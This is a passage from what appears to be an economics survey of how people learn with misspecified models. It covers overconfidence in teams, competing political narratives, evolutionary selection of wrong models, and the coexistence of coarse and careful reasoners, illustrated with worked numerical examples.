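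In one of Ba and Gindin's examples, two engineers work on parts of the same project. With simple numbers, each engineer's payoff is her ability, plus the project's quality times the sum of their efforts, plus the product of their efforts, minus the square of her own effort. Suppose the true quality is 10 and effort can't fall below 5. If both engineers judged themselves correctly, each would choose an effort of 10.

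Now suppose each overestimates her ability by 42. If both kept their effort at 10, they would estimate the project's quality at 7.9. If only one of them could adjust her effort, she would work less because she thinks the project is poor, and her estimate would fall slightly further, to 7.8. If both can adjust, each one's lower effort makes the other's results worse, and their efforts and estimates both fall to 7, where their results are exactly what they expect. Ba and Gindin call this mutually reinforcing learning.

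One person's error can also limit the other's. Suppose two investors put money into the same industry, and each one's investment reduces the other's return. Both overestimate their skill at choosing companies, so they blame the industry for disappointing returns and underestimate its prospects. When one invests less, the other has reason to invest more. The industry's prospects then affect her returns more, so a smaller error about them is enough to explain her disappointing results.

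For example, suppose two investors in an industry each receive a payoff equal to her ability, plus the industry's quality times her investment, minus her investment times her rival's, minus the square of her investment. The true quality is 12, each overestimates her own ability by 6, and each must invest at least 2. If both judged their abilities correctly, each would invest 4. If her rival always invests 4, an investor who overestimates her ability estimates the quality at 10. If her rival can also adjust, she estimates it at 10.2.

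Both investors also earn more than they would without their errors, about 17.7 instead of 16 (leaving out ability), because overconfidence makes them compete less hard. So a wrong model can be profitable when several people hold one, whereas Ba and Gindin find that this kind of error never raises the payoff of someone acting alone. One limitation, which Murooka and Yamamoto point out, is that this work assumes everyone knows how everyone else is mistaken.

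### When people choose the more hopeful story

People may also move between models. Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, study a public that adopts whichever combination of causal story and policy gives it the most hope. They argue that this is plausible in politics because a single voter has little influence and so loses almost nothing by believing something pleasant.

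The 2018 version of Eliaz and Spiegler's paper gives an example about a hostile foreign regime, which can be retold in terms of sanctions. The regime falls half the time, whether or not there are sanctions. Nationalism is strong only when there are sanctions and the regime survives. Doves say sanctions cause nationalism, which keeps the regime in power. Hawks say that nationalism rises and falls by itself, and that sanctions can bring down the regime when nationalism is weak.

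Both stories draw on real patterns in the data. If sanctions have been in place for a share α of the time, nationalism has been weak 1 − α/2 of the time, and the regime has fallen in 1/(2 − α) of the periods when nationalism was weak. Doves think nationalism will always be weak without sanctions, so they expect the regime to fall 1/(2 − α) of the time if there are none. Hawks notice that the regime has always fallen when there were sanctions and nationalism was weak, so they expect sanctions to succeed whenever nationalism is weak, which they think will be 1 − α/2 of the time.

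| Past use of sanctions | Chance of regime change without sanctions, according to doves | Chance of regime change with sanctions, according to hawks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 59% | 85% |
| 59% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% | 55% |

Each story becomes less attractive as its own policy becomes more common. The hawks offer more hope and gain support when sanctions have been rare, and the doves do when sanctions have been common. The two stories are equally attractive, and both survive, when sanctions have been in place about 59% of the time, although the true chance is always 50%. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to interpret this as the two stories taking turns in dominating public opinion. They also point out that the data behind each story refute the other, so the result depends on people not checking either story against the other's data.

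This alternation has a different cause from the one in the crime example. There, nobody changes models, and the simple group returns to power because its estimate has risen. *A Model of Competing Narratives* treats the public as a single person, but *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) extends the approach to several social groups. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) finds that media companies trying to keep their audiences engaged can polarise beliefs by offering different people different stories, even if they provide no information.

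### What the evidence supports

Evidence on whether people choose hopeful stories is mixed. In *Competing Narratives in Action*, Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2024) followed the same people through the Covid-19 pandemic and found that their beliefs about whether precautions worked changed when their perceived risk changed, which a model of competing narratives could explain. But in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) describe experiments in which most people chose between stories by looking at the worst outcome each might lead to, not the best.

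Ambuehl and colleagues also report an experiment on learning from data that people produce themselves. It was based on the case of someone who mistakes a harmless symptom for the cause of a disease and takes a supplement that only hides the symptom. If she rarely takes it, the symptom and the disease appear together, so the supplement seems worth taking. If she always takes it, that link disappears and the supplement seems useless. In theory, she should end up taking it some of the time. When the experimenters changed the conditions, people's behaviour moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the theory implied. Their beliefs didn't fit any single causal model or mixture of models.

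Levy and colleagues support their own model with data on crime policy. In the United States, support for being tough on crime and changes in the imprisonment rate both declined from 1950 to 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and then declined until 2010. The link between opinion and imprisonment remained after controlling for crime rates and economic conditions, and patterns in the United Kingdom were similar.

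These swings fit the model, but they don't show that voters credited policing with the effects of other policies. In the model, the simple group gains faith in policing when the country is safer than the group expected. The American trends were also somewhat correlated with the level of crime, which suggests that some people wanted tougher policies simply because crime was high.

Political cycles can also arise when all voters have the same model. *Political social-learning* (Levy and Razin) studies voters who remember only a fixed number of recent periods. When the parties offer different policies and take turns in power, voters see both tried, learn which is better, and push both parties to adopt it. After a long consensus, nobody remembers the alternative, so the parties can return to the policies they prefer. If voters remembered everything, the parties would eventually agree permanently,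 though possibly on the worse policy.

Levy and Razin note that polarisation in the US Congress was high in the early 20th century, fell in the 1930s, stayed low until the late 1970s and has risen since. Cycles like this can't show whether voters have different models or short memories. Asking the same voters repeatedly to rate how well policing works would be more informative. If the model of Levy, Razin and Young is right, the simple group's ratings should rise while its opponents govern and fall while its own side governs.

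## Does success eliminate the groups with worse models?

In the crime example, the simple group stays the same size however badly its policies turn out. In business, by contrast, a shopkeeper who misjudges customers may have to close, and others may copy a shopkeeper who is doing well. Fudenberg and Lanzani study models that spread when their holders earn more, and show that many wrong ones survive even in the simplest case, where nobody's payoff depends on what other people do.

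### How models spread

Fudenberg and Lanzani imagine a very large population that faces the same decision in every generation. Each agent inherits a model from a parent, but not the parent's beliefs, data or habits. She fits the model to a record of the previous generation's actions and outcomes by choosing the explanation with the smallest KL divergence from that record, and takes the action that looks best under that explanation.

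A model's fitness is the average payoff its holders actually earn. A model with higher fitness grows relative to one with lower fitness, and two models with equal fitness keep the same relative shares. This rule, which economists call payoff monotonicity, doesn't specify how fast a model grows. Models can spread through biological inheritance, which suits a bias such as overconfidence, or through imitation, which suits a seller's ideas about demand. Fudenberg and Lanzani compare the process to cross-validation, in which a statistician fits several models to one part of the data and prefers those that do best on another part.

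The analysis starts with a population in which everyone has the same model, the resident model, and behaviour has settled into a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A tiny minority then adopts an entrant model, which usually contains all the resident model's explanations and some new ones. The equilibrium resists the entrant if behaviour can return to what it was before the minority adopted the new model.

Selection of this kind depends only on what people do, so it favours a better model only if that model changes somebody's behaviour. If the entrants take the same actions as the residents, they earn the same, and both models can keep their shares indefinitely. In a finite population, however, luck would eventually eliminate one of them.

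### Errors that fit the record

Suppose every seller in a town is like the one who charges 6, sells as much as she expects, and never learns that 5.25 would earn her more. A few sellers then begin to consider curved demand as well as straight-line demand. Their old explanation already fits the record perfectly, so no curve can fit it better, and they have no reason to change their price.

Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that every self-confirming equilibrium resists every entrant model that adds explanations to the resident one. The result doesn't cover entrants who experiment for the sake of experimenting. A seller who tried a price of 5.25 on a whim would earn more, and others might copy her. Fudenberg and Lanzani expect such experiments to be much rarer than changes of model prompted by data people can't explain. That seems doubtful for prices, which shops change for all sorts of reasons,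 but more plausible for a choice of career.

Errors that conflict with the evidence are less likely to last. If people see evidence against their model and are not already acting in the best way, a new model that includes the truth will upset the equilibrium. But people who notice that their model fits poorly may not think of the truth. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people faced with unexplained evidence made small adjustments and typically still left out the correct model. The outcome then depends on whether a model that is better but still wrong leads to better actions.

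### Two prices

Suppose average sales are again 42 minus 4 times the price, but sellers can charge only 2 or 10. On average, they sell 34 units and take in 68 at a price of 2, and sell 2 units and take in 20 at a price of 10. In the first version of the example, the sellers are sure that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by between 1.5 and 2.5 units, and that sales at a price of zero would be between 28 and 32.

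The only equilibrium has a quarter of the sellers charging 2 and the rest charging 10. Their best-fitting model is then that sales equal 30 minus 2.5 times the price. They therefore expect to sell 25 at the low price and 5 at the high one, for revenue of 50 either way. In fact their revenue averages 32.

Suppose a few sellers now consider slopes up to 2.6. They estimate sales at 30.8 minus 2.6 times the price, so they expect to earn 51.2 at the low price and 48 at the high one. They all charge 2, earn 68, and become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani call this the direct channel, in which a new model spreads because its holders earn more.

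In the second version, sellers consider slopes between 3 and 10/3, and sales at a price of zero between 33 and 40. This range is nearly the same as that of the monopolist who could never settle on a price. The best-fitting demand curve is 40 minus 10/3 times the price, and sellers expect about 66.7 from either price. Any share of low-price sellers between 7/8 and 35/36 is an equilibrium.

What a slightly wider model does here depends on that share:

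- If fewer than about 97% of sellers charge 2, the record includes enough sales at 10 to show that demand is steeper than sellers think. The entrants raise their estimate of the slope, charge 2 and spread.
- If more than about 97% charge 2, the main thing left to explain is that sales at 2 are slightly higher than expected, at 34 instead of 33.3. The entrants conclude that demand is higher at every price. That makes 10 look better, so they charge 10, earn 20 and die out.

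The result in the second case is sensitive to which explanations entrants can add. Fudenberg and Lanzani allow only explanations within a tiny distance of the old ones, so a seller who raises one estimate by the full distance can't also raise the other. Suppose instead that 35/36 of sellers charge 2, and that entrants can raise the limits on both numbers by 0.3. The entrants settle on 40.3 minus about 3.43 times the price. They expect about 66.9 from the low price and 59.7 from the high one, so they charge 2 and spread after all.

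People with a worse explanation can also do better. Suppose a seller is certain that sales are 33 minus 3 times the price. At the low price of 2, she expects to sell 27 units but sells 34, a far larger error than her neighbours make. But because she expects revenue of 54 at the low price and 30 at the high one, she always charges the low price, and on average she earns more than they do. Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that an entrant like this can upset the equilibrium, though they think people rarely discard the explanation that has worked best.

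### When a more realistic model earns less

Workers who mistake a progressive tax for a flat one can keep their mistake for a different reason. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version, a worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and her income is her effort plus a random shock with standard deviation 1. The tax takes one-sixth of income up to about 5.33 and eleven-twelfths of anything above that. The best effort is 4, but workers who assume a flat tax choose 5, notice that they pay about 21% on average, and see no reason to change.

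A few workers then drop the assumption that the tax is flat, and fit a smooth curve to the same record. The table compares what each group thinks extra effort will cost in tax with what it really costs:

| Increase in effort | True extra tax, on average | Workers who assume a flat tax | Workers who fit a curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

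Workers who assume a flat tax are nearly right about the first step and much too optimistic about the second. Those who fit a curve have seen incomes clustered around the point where the tax jumps, and they assume the tax rises in the same way at every income. They overestimate the cost of both steps and choose an effort of 3. This earns less than an effort of 5, so these entrants die out and the population keeps working too hard.

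A worker who had thought of a tax with two brackets could have found the truth and chosen 4. Whether the old model survives therefore depends on which alternative people try. Fudenberg and Lanzani think people are much more likely to drop one assumption at a time than several at once. They suggest this may help explain why Earth-centred astronomy lasted for more than a thousand years, since dropping either of its two central assumptions alone didn't improve its predictions.

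Sometimes the record lacks the evidence needed for a better model. Suppose objects are worth 1, 2 or 3 to their owners, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and that each is worth 3.1 more to a buyer than to its owner. The buyer names a price, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the object is worth to him. Offering 3 earns the buyer about 2.27 on average, and offering 2 earns 1.9.

Buyers who think quality has nothing to do with what owners will accept see only the objects they manage to buy. If they all offer 2, those objects are worth 1.75 to their owners on average. The buyers assume the rest are no better, expect only 1.85 from offering 3, and keep offering 2. A few may begin to suspect reluctant owners have better objects, but they can't confirm this from the record because nobody has bought one.

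If buyers' tastes vary, the keener ones offer 3, and the record then includes the results of those offers. Fudenberg and Lanzani conclude that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep such an error than a varied one. People in a varied group do different things, so their results show more of what the old model gets wrong.

Errors are also easier to remove when people can adjust their behaviour in small steps. In an example from Fudenberg and Lanzani, an instructor praises or criticises students after their first attempt at a task. The two attempts are unrelated, so students who did badly tend to improve and students who did well tend to slip, whatever the instructor says. But the instructor is certain that any difference in the first attempt carries over in full to the second, so he credits the improvement to his criticism and blames the decline on his praise.

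Instructors would do best to criticise only students who did worse than average. Suppose the harm from misplaced praise or criticism is such that they instead criticise everyone up to half a standard deviation above the average, or 69% of students. If a few instructors consider that only 90% of a difference might carry over, they lower the cut-off to 0.45 standard deviations and criticise 67%. They do slightly better and become more common. A series of such steps could remove the error entirely. In the tax example, however, workers can choose only among three levels of effort, so a very small change in their model would not change their choice.

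### A failure that teaches

An entrant model can also change the population's behaviour indirectly while earning less than the resident model, because the residents learn from the data that the entrants' actions produce.

Market stalls can illustrate one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples. A stallholder can sell umbrellas in town, sun hats on the beach, or ice cream on the beach. Umbrellas earn 1 if it rains, sun hats earn 1 if it doesn't, and ice cream earns 1 if tourists come. It rains on two-thirds of days in her town and on a quarter of days in the next one, while tourists come on three-quarters of days, whatever the weather. Everyone believes the chance of rain is exactly one half in both towns. Nobody works on the beach, so nobody knows how often tourists come, and everyone guesses less than half the time. All the stallholders sell umbrellas and earn two-thirds on average.

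A few of them begin to consider other chances of rain, but still assume the two towns are alike. Across both towns it rains on about 46% of days, so they decide rain is slightly less likely than not and switch to hats, earning only one-third. But once they are on the beach, the record shows how often tourists come. Stallholders with the old model accept this easily, because they had always considered any number of tourists possible. They switch to ice cream and earn three-quarters.

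Fudenberg and Lanzani see the same pattern in the history of thalidomide. Doctors who noticed that insomnia and morning sickness were similar began to prescribe the drug to pregnant women, with terrible effects on their babies. The disaster showed that thalidomide stops blood vessels from growing, and doctors later used it successfully to treat myeloma, a cancer. They already believed that a drug with this property would help, so this use didn't require a new model.

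This channel works only if the residents were already nearly indifferent between their usual action and another. If their usual action is the best one under every explanation that fits the record equally well, a small amount of new data won't change what they do.

### What happens to mixtures of models

In all these examples, a population with one model meets a small group with another. Fudenberg and Lanzani define a steady state as a state where everyone has the same model. People may still act differently, and may hold different beliefs if several explanations fit equally well. So we can learn more from their results about which errors last than about which mixtures of models last.

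They do give one example in which two models last together. Three options, A, B and C, really succeed 50%, 1% and 2% of the time. Each model contains two explanations:

| Explanation | Success of A | Success of B | Success of C | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1, first | 50% | 90% | 2% | B |
| Model 1, second | 50% | 30% | 10% | A |
| Model 2, first | 50% | 1% | 90% | C |
| Model 2, second | 50% | 10% | 30% | A |

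Suppose most people have been choosing C, which hardly ever works. For holders of model 1, their first explanation fits these results best, so they choose B. For holders of model 2, their second fits best, so they choose A. In the next generation the record is full of failures of B, so holders of model 1 switch to A and holders of model 2 go back to C. Each group does well in one generation and disastrously in the next.

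Fudenberg and Lanzani choose a growth rule under which the successful group jumps from 10% of the population to 90% every time. Both models then survive forever, and the average success rate stays below 7%, although everyone could get 50% by choosing A. But the survival of both models depends on that rule. If each model instead grows in proportion to its payoff, as evolutionary theorists often assume, the ratio of model 1 to model 2 rises by a factor of 25 in one generation and falls by a factor of 50 in the next. The ratio therefore halves every two generations, and model 1 eventually disappears.

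### Selection among ways of learning

The sellers who can charge 2 or 10 could see from the record that charging 2 brings in 68 and charging 10 brings in 20. They ignore this because they use the record only to estimate demand. Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, ask what happens if selection acts on how people learn instead of on their models.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and people earn a dollar for each correct call. Their model allows only 0.45 and 0.9 as the probability of heads. A Bayesian settles on 0.45 because its KL divergence from the truth is smaller (about 0.13, versus 0.15 for 0.9). The Bayesian therefore calls tails and is right 30% of the time. Someone who settled on 0.9 would call heads and be right 70% of the time, as often as someone who knew the true probability. People whose way of learning leads them to 0.9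 could therefore displace the Bayesians, and people who knew the truth would have no advantage over them.

Massari and Newton describe one such way of learning, which they call generalized Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies the weight on each explanation by e raised to the payoff that the explanation's recommended action would have earned, whereas a Bayesian multiplies it by the probability the explanation gave to what happened. In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds on 0.9 by about 2.7, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the odds on 0.9 have grown by a factor of e⁴⁰, while a Bayesian who started with even odds would favour 0.45 by about 14 to 1.

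They prove that a population can be stable against entrants with other learning rules only if its members already take the best action their model can justify. Since sellers can find explanations that justify either price, the stable outcome is for all of them to charge 2. Competition between learning rules therefore eliminates mixtures of prices that might survive competition between models.

The generalized rule needs more information than Bayes' rule does. A person who called tails knows what heads would have earned, but a seller who charged 2 doesn't know how much she would have sold at 10. She would have to try that price herself or see the records of sellers who did.

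The beliefs that result may also be useful for only one purpose. Someone who has settled on 0.9 because it leads to correct calls would pay 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, and would lose 15 cents a toss on average. Given the same two candidates, the underreacting learners in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* would put about four-ninths of their belief on 0.45 and five-ninths on 0.9, and so forecast heads at 70%. They would call heads too, but would turn down the ticket.

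Even the ranking of two wrong explanations can depend on the decision. In an example from Massari and Newton, people divide a fixed sum between heads and tails, and their payoff is the logarithm of the amount they placed on the side that comes up. They divide the sum in proportion to their beliefs, so the explanation with the smallest KL divergence has the highest expected payoff. Here 0.45 beats 0.9, though it loses badly when people just call the toss. Their later paper, *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option* (2022), proposes a goal for learners that can be adjusted to select the models that evolution would favour.

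### The value of learning quickly

So far, a group's success has depended on where its beliefs end up. But people often have to act on limited evidence, and then a group can fall behind because it learns slowly. *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2024) compares biased learners by what they would actually earn. It finds that when people see a lot of evidence, an index of how fast their beliefs converge gives a ranking that holds in every decision.

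The index measures how unlikely people are to see misleading evidence. Suppose someone is learning whether she has high or low ability from a series of good and bad results. At a certain share of good results, she can't tell which is true. For each level of ability, the KL divergence measures how badly the true process fits a record with that share. The index w is the smaller of the two divergences. Her chance of choosing wrongly after T results falls roughly like e^(−wT).

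In an earlier version of the paper, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) apply this to people who react more strongly to good news about themselves than to bad. They cite estimates by Möbius and colleagues that people reacted 27% as strongly as they should have to good news and 17% as strongly as they should have to bad news. Suppose people with high ability get good results 80% of the time and people with low ability 20%. An unbiased learner is undecided when half the results are good, which makes w about 0.22. Someone with the estimated bias is undecided when only 39% are good, which makes her w about 0.09. If both start with even odds and have to say whether their ability is high or low, after 20 results the biased learner is wrong about 1.6% of the time and the unbiased one about 0.16%.

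For long records, only the ratio between a person's reactions to good and bad news matters. A person who reacts to all news with a tenth of the correct strength is undecided at 50%, like an unbiased learner, so her w is also 0.22. A person who reacts correctly to good news but with 90% of the correct strength to bad news has a w of about 0.19. In any decision where the answer matters, the second person eventually does worse, even though she looks far less biased.

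The order can reverse after a single result. One good result should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%, but the first person gets only to 53%, so she would turn down many bets that she ought to take. Selection could therefore favour different groups depending on how much evidence people usually have before they must act.

Frick and colleagues also show that people who consider the truth possible can do worse than people who don't. Suppose a manager judges workers by their projects. Good workers actually succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 20%. A cautious manager considers these rates possible, but also thinks the projects may be easy, in which case good workers would succeed 90% of the time and poor ones 50%. A second manager is wrongly certain that the rates are 85% and 30%.

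If a worker succeeds in 13 of 20 projects, the cautious manager can't easily tell whether he is a good worker on normal projects or a poor one on easy projects. If she starts by treating every possibility as equally likely, she misjudges about 8.7% of good workers after 20 projects, while the second manager misjudges about 1%. Both rarely misjudge poor workers. Firms that copied the more successful manager would adopt the model that leaves out the truth.

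Frick and colleagues compare payoffs but don't model how groups grow or shrink, so this last step goes beyond their results. The advantage would also get smaller as records got longer. After several hundred projects per worker, both managers would almost always judge correctly, so their success would hardly differ.

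## When do two models settle into a stable mixture?

Fudenberg and Lanzani study single-agent decisions, where nobody reacts to anyone else's beliefs, so a wrong model can at best lead its holders to the right action. When people compete or cooperate, a wrong model can also change how others treat its holders. He and Libgober show that a small group with a wrong model can then earn more than the people around them who understand the game perfectly. In some games, the two groups settle into fixed shares of the population.

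### How the groups meet and learn

In He and Libgober's framework, the population has two groups, each with its own model. In every period, each agent plays a game with a random member of the whole population. Agents can see which group their opponent belongs to and may treat the two groups differently.

Each agent adopts the explanation in her model that best fits the results of all her matches. If 90% of the population belongs to group A, matches against A make up 90% of her data. She knows that the game is the same whoever she plays, so what she learns from one group affects how she plays against the other.

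The group with the higher true payoff grows. Because the groups' shares change much more slowly than beliefs, we can hold the shares fixed, work out how everyone behaves, and then see which group earns more. Two models can coexist at steady shares only if each group earns more than the other whenever its share falls slightly below its long-run level.

### An error that makes a rival back down

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Each unit either firm produces lowers the price by 1, and each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus their total output. A firm that knows this and expects its rival to produce q does best to produce (12 − q)/2. Two such firms each produce 4 units, make 4 per unit and earn 16.

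Now a few firms enter that are certain each unit lowers the price by only 1/2. They don't know the general level of demand, so they estimate it from the prices they see. Because they think extra output lowers the price so little, they each produce 6. A resident firm that recognises an entrant expects this and cuts its output to 3. Profit per unit is then 3, so the entrant earns 18 and the resident earns 9. The entrant concludes that profit per unit would be 7.5 if nobody produced. Subtracting half of the total output of 9 gives the 3 it observes, so it has no reason to doubt its model.

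An entrant that puts the slope at s produces 12/(2s + 1). Small errors in the right direction help, but large ones don't:

| Believed slope | Entrant's output | Resident's output | Entrant's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A firm that could commit to an output before its rival moved would choose 6. A firm that understood the market could announce that it would produce 6, but its rival would have no reason to believe it, because a firm whose rival produces 3 does best to produce 4.5. The entrant's error makes its threat to produce 6 credible. Errors also led the two overconfident investors described earlier to earn more than 16, but in the opposite way, by making both of them hold back.

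The entrants gain only because they rule out the correct slope. If they considered every slope between 0.5 and 1.5, they could learn the correct one, produce 4 and earn the same 16 as everyone else. He and Libgober point out that when agents know one another's strategies, an entrant model that only adds explanations to a correct resident model is never sure to do better than the resident model.

This error drives out the correct model instead of leading to a mixture. As the entrants spread, they meet each other more often, and their estimate falls from 7.5 towards 7.2. When nearly every firm is an entrant, two entrants that meet produce 4.8 each and earn about 11.5 each, while a correct firm that meets an entrant earns only about 10.2. The entrants also stay ahead at every share in between. Every firm ends up earning 11.5 instead of 16, because selection favours firms that do better than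 others, even if all of them end up earning less.

### Errors about what the rival will do

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study people who understand the game but misjudge their opponents' behaviour. In one example, a firm is certain that its rival produces nothing, so it produces as much as a monopolist would. The rival then produces less, and the firm's profit rises by 12.5%, from 1/9 to 1/8.

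The gain depends on the rival adjusting its output. If the resident in the earlier example kept producing 4 whatever it saw, an entrant that produced 6 would earn only 12. Heller and Winter conclude that stubborn beliefs can protect an ordinary equilibrium, provided the beliefs are correct at that equilibrium.

They also find that the errors that last usually involve wishful thinking, where people believe their opponents' behaviour is more favourable to them than it is. For example, two shops might each sell 12 units, minus their own price, plus their rival's price, with goods that cost nothing to supply. If both owners predict each other's price accurately, each charges 12 and earns 144. An owner who stubbornly believes that her rival charges 24 will charge 18. If her rival is accurate, he will respond by charging 15. The stubborn owner then sells 9 units and earns 162, while her rival earns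 225.

If owners meet at random and the more successful type spreads, these two types can coexist. When stubborn owners are rare, they earn 162 and accurate ones earn 144. But against a stubborn owner, another stubborn owner earns 216 and an accurate one earns 225. The shares settle when two-thirds of owners are stubborn and both types earn 198 on average.

A stubborn owner who faces an accurate rival expects to sell 18 units but sells 9, and she might notice the gap. Heller and Winter don't model how beliefs form, so nothing in their theory makes her reconsider. They suggest that people keep such beliefs by reading only newspapers they agree with, by following an ideology, or because of traits such as narcissism. These habits and traits also let others see what they believe.

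This kind of advantage cannot arise in some games. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Heller and Winter prove that each player's payoff is the same as it would be without biases. Errors about an opponent also make no difference to a player whose best action is the same whatever the opponent does.

### When an error has to be flexible

If people always played the same game, an entrant could do as well with a fixed belief as with a model that learns. But the best commitment may differ between games. In an example from He and Libgober, two games are equally likely, and each lasts long enough for people to learn from their results. Players choose one of three actions, and the numbers below are their chances of success. An entrant always faces a resident who recognises her and chooses the best response.

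| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents with the correct model | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Entrant who always chooses the first action | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Entrant who always chooses the second action | 30% | 14% | 22% |
| Entrant who always chooses the third action | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Entrant who learns | 30% | 50% | 40% |

The learning entrant wrongly believes that her chance of success depends only on her own action, an error He and Libgober compare to an "illusion of control". Her model contains two explanations. Under the first, the three actions succeed 10%, 30% and 20% of the time, so she should choose the second action. Under the second, they succeed 50%, 14% and 40% of the time, so she should choose the first action.

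Suppose she starts with the first explanation but is in game 2. She chooses the second action and expects to succeed 30% of the time. She succeeds only 14% of the time, the rate the other explanation predicts, so she switches to that explanation and chooses the first action, the best commitment in game 2. The same process corrects her if she starts with the wrong explanation in game 1. No fixed belief can beat the residents here, even one that leads to different actions against different opponents.

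He and Libgober prove that a correct population is vulnerable to some misspecified entrant whenever a player could gain by committing in at least one of the games. The proof assumes that there are finitely many games and actions, and that people can tell from their results which game they are in. But the entrant's model is built to produce the best commitment in every game, and it is hard to see why anyone would come to hold it. He and Libgober acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain which errors appear.

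Learning can also reverse the effect of an error. In *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of their paper, He and Libgober (2020) study firms that each receive private information about demand. Some entrants overestimate how similar their rival's information is to their own, and others underestimate it. If entrants meet rivals at random and have to learn how strongly output affects the price, those who overestimate the similarity earn more than correct firms, and those who underestimate it earn less. If they already know how output affects the price, the ranking reverses. The error affects an entrant's output directly, but it also distorts what the entrant learns about prices, which has an opposite and stronger effect.

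Both rankings reverse again if entrants meet only each other, because then it pays to compete less. The firms that misjudge the slope of demand show how much this matters:

| Believed slope | Profit if entrants meet only residents | Profit if entrants meet only each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 18 |

### Weak when rare, strong when common

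Because beliefs depend on whom people meet, a model can fail when it is rare and succeed when it is common. In He and Libgober's example, two people each invest 1 or 2. Productivity equals their total investment, plus a random shock that averages zero. Each receives productivity times her own investment, and investing 2 has an extra cost, here 5.5. On average, two people who invest 1 earn 2 each, and two who invest 2 earn 2.5 each. If they choose differently, the one who invests 1 earns 3 and the other earns 0.5. Each person therefore earns more by investing 1, whatever the other does.

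Group A understands this and always invests 1. Group B thinks productivity is b times total investment, minus 6, and estimates b from experience. When B is rare, its members nearly always meet members of A. They invest 2, see a productivity of 3 from a total investment of 3, and conclude that b is 3. If b were 3, investing 2 against someone who invests 1 would be better than investing 1, so they keep investing 2 and earn 0.5.

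When B is common, its members mostly meet each other. They see a productivity of 4 from a total investment of 4, so they estimate b to be 2.5. They still invest 2 with each other, but investing 2 against someone who invests 1 now looks like a mistake. They therefore invest only 1 when they meet a member of A, who can no longer take advantage of them.

| Average payoff | When B is rare | When B is common |
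| --- | --- | --- |
| A against A | 2 | 2 |
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| B against A | 0.5 | 2 |
| B against B | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When B is rare, A does better against both groups. Once B is common, its members earn 2.5 and members of A earn 2. If the shocks are normally distributed, B earns more whenever it makes up more than three-sevenths of the population. So this game has no stable mixture, and the starting shares decide which model survives. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal. They prove that it can't happen if each group has only one possible explanation of the game, because then each group's earnings against the other don't depend on their shares.

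### A mixture of coarse and careful reasoners

He and Libgober's main example of coexistence is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. There are at most K moves. Continuing raises the players' combined payoff by g, but whoever continues loses l if the other player stops at the next move. With K = 6, g = 1 and l = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| Who stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
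| --- | --- | --- |
| First player, at move 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player, at move 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| First player, at move 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second player, at move 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| First player, at move 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second player, at move 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |

Two players with correct models stop immediately, and both get 0. The second player would stop at move 6, because she gets 4.5 by stopping and 3 by continuing. Expecting this, the first player would stop at move 5, so the second would stop at move 4, and so on back to move 1.

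Coarse reasoners know the payoffs, but they assume an opponent is equally likely to stop at each move. Economists call this analogy-based reasoning. When a coarse reasoner plays first, her opponents continue at moves 2 and 4 and stop at move 6, so she puts the chance of stopping at one-third each time. At move 5, she thinks continuing gives her a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 1.5. She expects to gain about 0.17 on average, so she continues. But her opponent always stops at move 6, so she loses 1.5.

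People with correct models treat the two groups differently. They stop at once when they meet each other. Against a coarse reasoner, they keep going until the last moment at which stopping pays, which is move 5 if they play first and move 6 if they play second. Each player is equally likely to go first, so the average payoffs are:

| | Against a correct player | Against a coarse player |
| --- | --- | --- |
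| Correct player gets | 0 | (2 + 4.5)/2 = 3.25 |
| Coarse player gets | (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 | (0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2.5 |

Coarse players earn more against correct players than correct players earn against each other, because their willingness to continue gets the game started. Against coarse players, though, correct players earn more because they avoid the loss at the end. If a share x of the population is coarse, average earnings are 3.25x for correct players and 1.25(1 − x) + 2.5x for coarse ones. Both groups earn about 2.03 when x is 62.5%. At 50%, coarse players earn 1.88 and correct players earn 1.63, so the coarse share grows. At 75%, coarse players earn 2.19 and correct players earn 2.44, so the coarse share shrinks.

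The general formula comes from the same comparison. Against a coarse opponent, a correct player earns l/2 more than a coarse one would, because she avoids the loss l in the half of her games in which she plays first. Against a correct opponent, a coarse player earns [g(K − 2) − l]/2 more than a correct one would. The two advantages balance when

x = 1 − l/[g(K − 2)].

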